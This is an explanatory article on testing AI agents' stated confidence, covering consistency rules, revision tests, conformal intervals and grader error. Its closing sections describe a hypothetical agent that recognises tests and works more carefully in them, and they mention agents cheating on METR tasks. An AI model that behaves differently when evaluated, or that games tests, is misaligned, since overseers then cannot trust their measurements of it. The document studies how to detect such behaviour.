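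**Extrapolation from shorter tasks** needs the fewest long tasks but relies on the strongest assumption. A correction that depends on task length, like the two-number formula in the previous section, can use results from tasks of every length. Its predictions for untested lengths depend on the form of the correction, and reasonable forms can give enormously different predictions. One partial check is to fit the correction on tasks under four hours and see how well it predicts the results of eight-hour tasks. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the correction works at 160 hours, but a correction that fails at eight hours shouldn't be used for longer tasks.

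Correcting an average error takes fewer runs than any of the above. On the HotpotQA questions, recalibrating with 25 labelled runs gave a lower TC-ECE than the model's own estimate in about three-quarters of resamples, and recalibrating with 200 did so almost every time. The extra labels did not improve how well the recalibrated estimate ranked runs. The runs averaged only three steps.

### Checks that need no outcomes

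For tasks that take months, or for forecasts about 2030, there may be no outcomes to compare an agent's probabilities with, but testers can still check whether those probabilities are consistent with each other.

The easiest rule to apply is that a task can't be more likely to succeed than a part it requires. If an agent gives itself a 60% chance of migrating a database and a 70% chance of migrating it and then passing all the tests, at least one figure is wrong. For long tasks, a tester could describe the first hour of a project, the first day and the whole project, ask about each in a separate session, and check that the stated chance of success never rises as the work gets longer.

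In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules of this kind on questions about future events. They counted a violation when forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. An event can't be likelier than something it implies, but OpenAI's o1-mini broke this rule in 27% of cases on questions from forecasting platforms and 18% on questions drawn from news articles. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so anyone can test long-range forecasts now.

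Newer models do better on the simplest rules. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in the English test. But in 28% to 33% of cases, all five models tested broke another rule, which requires an estimate to move in one direction as the size of a cause increases. Task length is such a cause, so a model that follows the first rule might still give a nine-hour job better odds of success than a six-hour one.

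A more demanding check splits a question by some unknown fact. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that a library's documentation is up to date. It expects to finish the job with probability 70% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Its overall estimate should be

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) ran this check on seven recent models. Each question came with a short set of records, such as a news source's track record, and the model gave each probability in a separate session. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its recombined ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 was much less consistent.

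Every question had an exact correct answer, so Potash could compare consistency with accuracy. Within each model, the most inconsistent answers were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as the most consistent ones. Part of this link is automatic, since two different answers can't both be right. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, its recombined answer was usually more accurate, while Haiku's direct answer was closer on average.

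Asking the same question in different words helps to separate random variation from a stable contradiction. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent overall, but Gemini's inconsistencies persisted more across wordings. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them.

### Testing whether revisions are predictable

An agent's current estimate shouldn't predict its next revision, and a tester can check this during a run. *Martingale Score* fits a straight line to the change in a model's estimate against its starting value. The slope should be zero, and a positive slope means that estimates move further in the direction they already leaned. With a slope of 0.04, an estimate that starts at 90% rises 2 points more than one that starts at 40%.

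The slope was positive in 51 of 54 setups in which a model reasoned step by step. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. On questions about future events, setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores, so the test gave some information about accuracy without using outcomes.

On long runs, noise in the estimates can invalidate this kind of test because it looks like overreaction. Suppose an agent's real belief stays at 50%, but its stated estimate varies randomly by about 5 points. Akke and colleagues show that the noise adds twice its variance to the squared change at every step, here 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. Over 50 steps that adds up to 0.25, which is all the movement a rational agent starting at 50% should show between its first estimate and the outcome.

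Their correction predicts each change from the estimate one step earlier, whose noise can't have affected the change:

corrected slope = Cov(p_(t+1) − p_t, p_(t−1)) / Cov(p_t, p_(t−1))

For a simulated rational agent with noisy readings, the ordinary slope was −0.035, which would have counted as overreaction. The corrected slope was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next. An agent that can see its previous estimates may repeat them, so it is safer to ask for each estimate in a separate copy of the conversation.

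### Why consistency isn't calibration

An agent that gives a 60% chance of success for every task at every step passes the part-and-whole rule and never makes a predictable revision. If it succeeds 5% of the time, it is overconfident by 55 percentage points. Paleka and colleagues note that constant 50% forecasts pass several of their checks. Such a forecaster would fail stricter rules, because it gives a 50% chance to two events happening together when its other answers imply 25%. But an agent whose probabilities are all consistent with each other passes every rule of this kind, even if those probabilities are wrong. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model in Potash's test, would have a typical error of about 8 percentage points for estimates near 50%.

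Making a model's forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to follow particular consistency rules more closely, but the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other rules.

A failed check is much more informative than a passed one because it proves that at least one estimate is wrong, even for a year-long task that nobody has started.

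### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction uses an agent's past errors to set intervals that contain a promised share of outcomes. Suppose someone has running-time forecasts and actual times for 19 finished runs, and writes each error as a factor, so that a forecast of one hour for a three-hour run is off by a factor of 3. To promise coverage of 1 − α, sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take number

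k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage with 19 runs, k is 18. If the 18th error is a factor of 4, a two-hour forecast becomes an interval from 30 minutes to 8 hours.

The interval then has at least a 90% probability of containing the actual time, even if the forecasts are poor, though poor forecasts make it wider. This guarantee requires the new run and the past runs to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. A finite interval also requires at least nine past runs. With only five, the formula uses the sixth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide to guarantee 90%.

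The 90% coverage is an average over all tasks. If nine-tenths of an agent's tasks are short and 97% of those fall inside their intervals, overall coverage can be 90% even if only 27% of the long tasks fall inside theirs. Setting intervals separately for each band of task lengths fixes this if each band has enough finished runs.

Exchangeability often fails for agents. A new model, a new customer or a move to longer projects makes the old errors a poor guide to the next one. If certain kinds of task become more common, a tester can give past tasks of that kind more weight. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes a version with this weighting. Weighting can't help with 40-hour tasks if every past task took less than four hours, because there are no similar tasks to give more weight to.

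That method samples an agent's answer to each question several times and returns a set of candidate answers. Its guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable, but the samples don't have to be independent. If the samples are too alike to be informative, the set grows but the guarantee still holds.

A 95% guarantee at each of 20 steps gives no guarantee for the whole run, because the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 20 × 5% = 100%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) starts from this sum, called the Bonferroni bound, because it holds however the steps depend on each other. A 90% guarantee for the run would require 99.5% at each step, which takes at least 199 past runs.

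*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) avoids the division by treating each run as one example and keeping only its worst score. The steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, and nine past runs are again enough for a 90% guarantee. The runs must still be exchangeable, so a limit set on 30-step runs may not hold for a 300-step run, which has more chances to produce a very bad step.

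Another method loosens its threshold after each miss and tightens it after each success. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains agents with such a threshold. Its coverage reaches the target only in the long run, and only if the agent's behaviour becomes stable. If an agent finishes one project a week, the method adjusts its threshold about 50 times a year, and the developer may replace the model before the year ends.

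Conformal methods can also help after a failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) presents a method that finds a continuous range of steps containing the decisive error with a chosen probability. A user can then restore the agent to a point before that range. In a 200-step run, knowing that the error is between steps 40 and 65 with 90% probability would save most of the search.

### When the grades are wrong

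All the checks that use outcomes assume that the grades are right. If a grader passes a share f of failed runs and rejects a share r of successful ones, an agent with true success rate s appears to succeed at a rate of

s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f

Suppose a grader passes 15% of failed tasks and rejects 5% of completed ones. An agent that completes 90% of short tasks and 20% of long ones will appear to complete 87% and 31%. If it states its true rates as its confidence, it will look overconfident by 3 points on short tasks and underconfident by 11 points on long ones. Training on those grades would teach it to be too confident about long tasks.

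If both error rates are known, the true rate is the observed rate minus f, divided by 1 − r − f. For the long tasks, that gives (31% − 15%) / 80% = 20%. An expert can estimate the error rates by regrading a random sample of passed and failed runs. Each band of task lengths should have its own sample, because a hidden flaw is easier to miss in a week's work than in ten lines of code.

Graders also have to agree on what counts as success, and the request for the agent's confidence should use the same definition. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. An agent could therefore be calibrated about passing the tests but overconfident about producing work that someone would accept. The scoring of cheating can matter even more. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending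 on how it scored cheating.

### When the agent recognises the test

Even correct grades only describe how the agent behaves during tests. Suppose an agent recognises tests and checks its work more carefully in them. It succeeds on 60% of test tasks and 40% of similar tasks at work, and states 60% confidence in both settings. It is then perfectly calibrated in the test but overconfident by 20 percentage points at work. Comparing its stated confidence in the two settings wouldn't reveal the problem, because only the success rate differs.

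Asking an agent for its confidence can reveal that it is being tested. Barkan and colleagues told their models that the estimates were being evaluated for accuracy. An agent told this may estimate more carefully than one whose user casually asks how likely it is to finish.

Making test tasks look like real work reduces the risk, but grading real work addresses it more directly. A company could ask the agent for its confidence in the same words on every job, then have an expert grade a random sample of finished jobs, without telling the agent which ones. The sample has to be random because the jobs that users complain about are mostly failures. Ninety-six graded jobs would measure the success rate to within about 10 percentage points, though collecting that many could take a long time when each project lasts a month.
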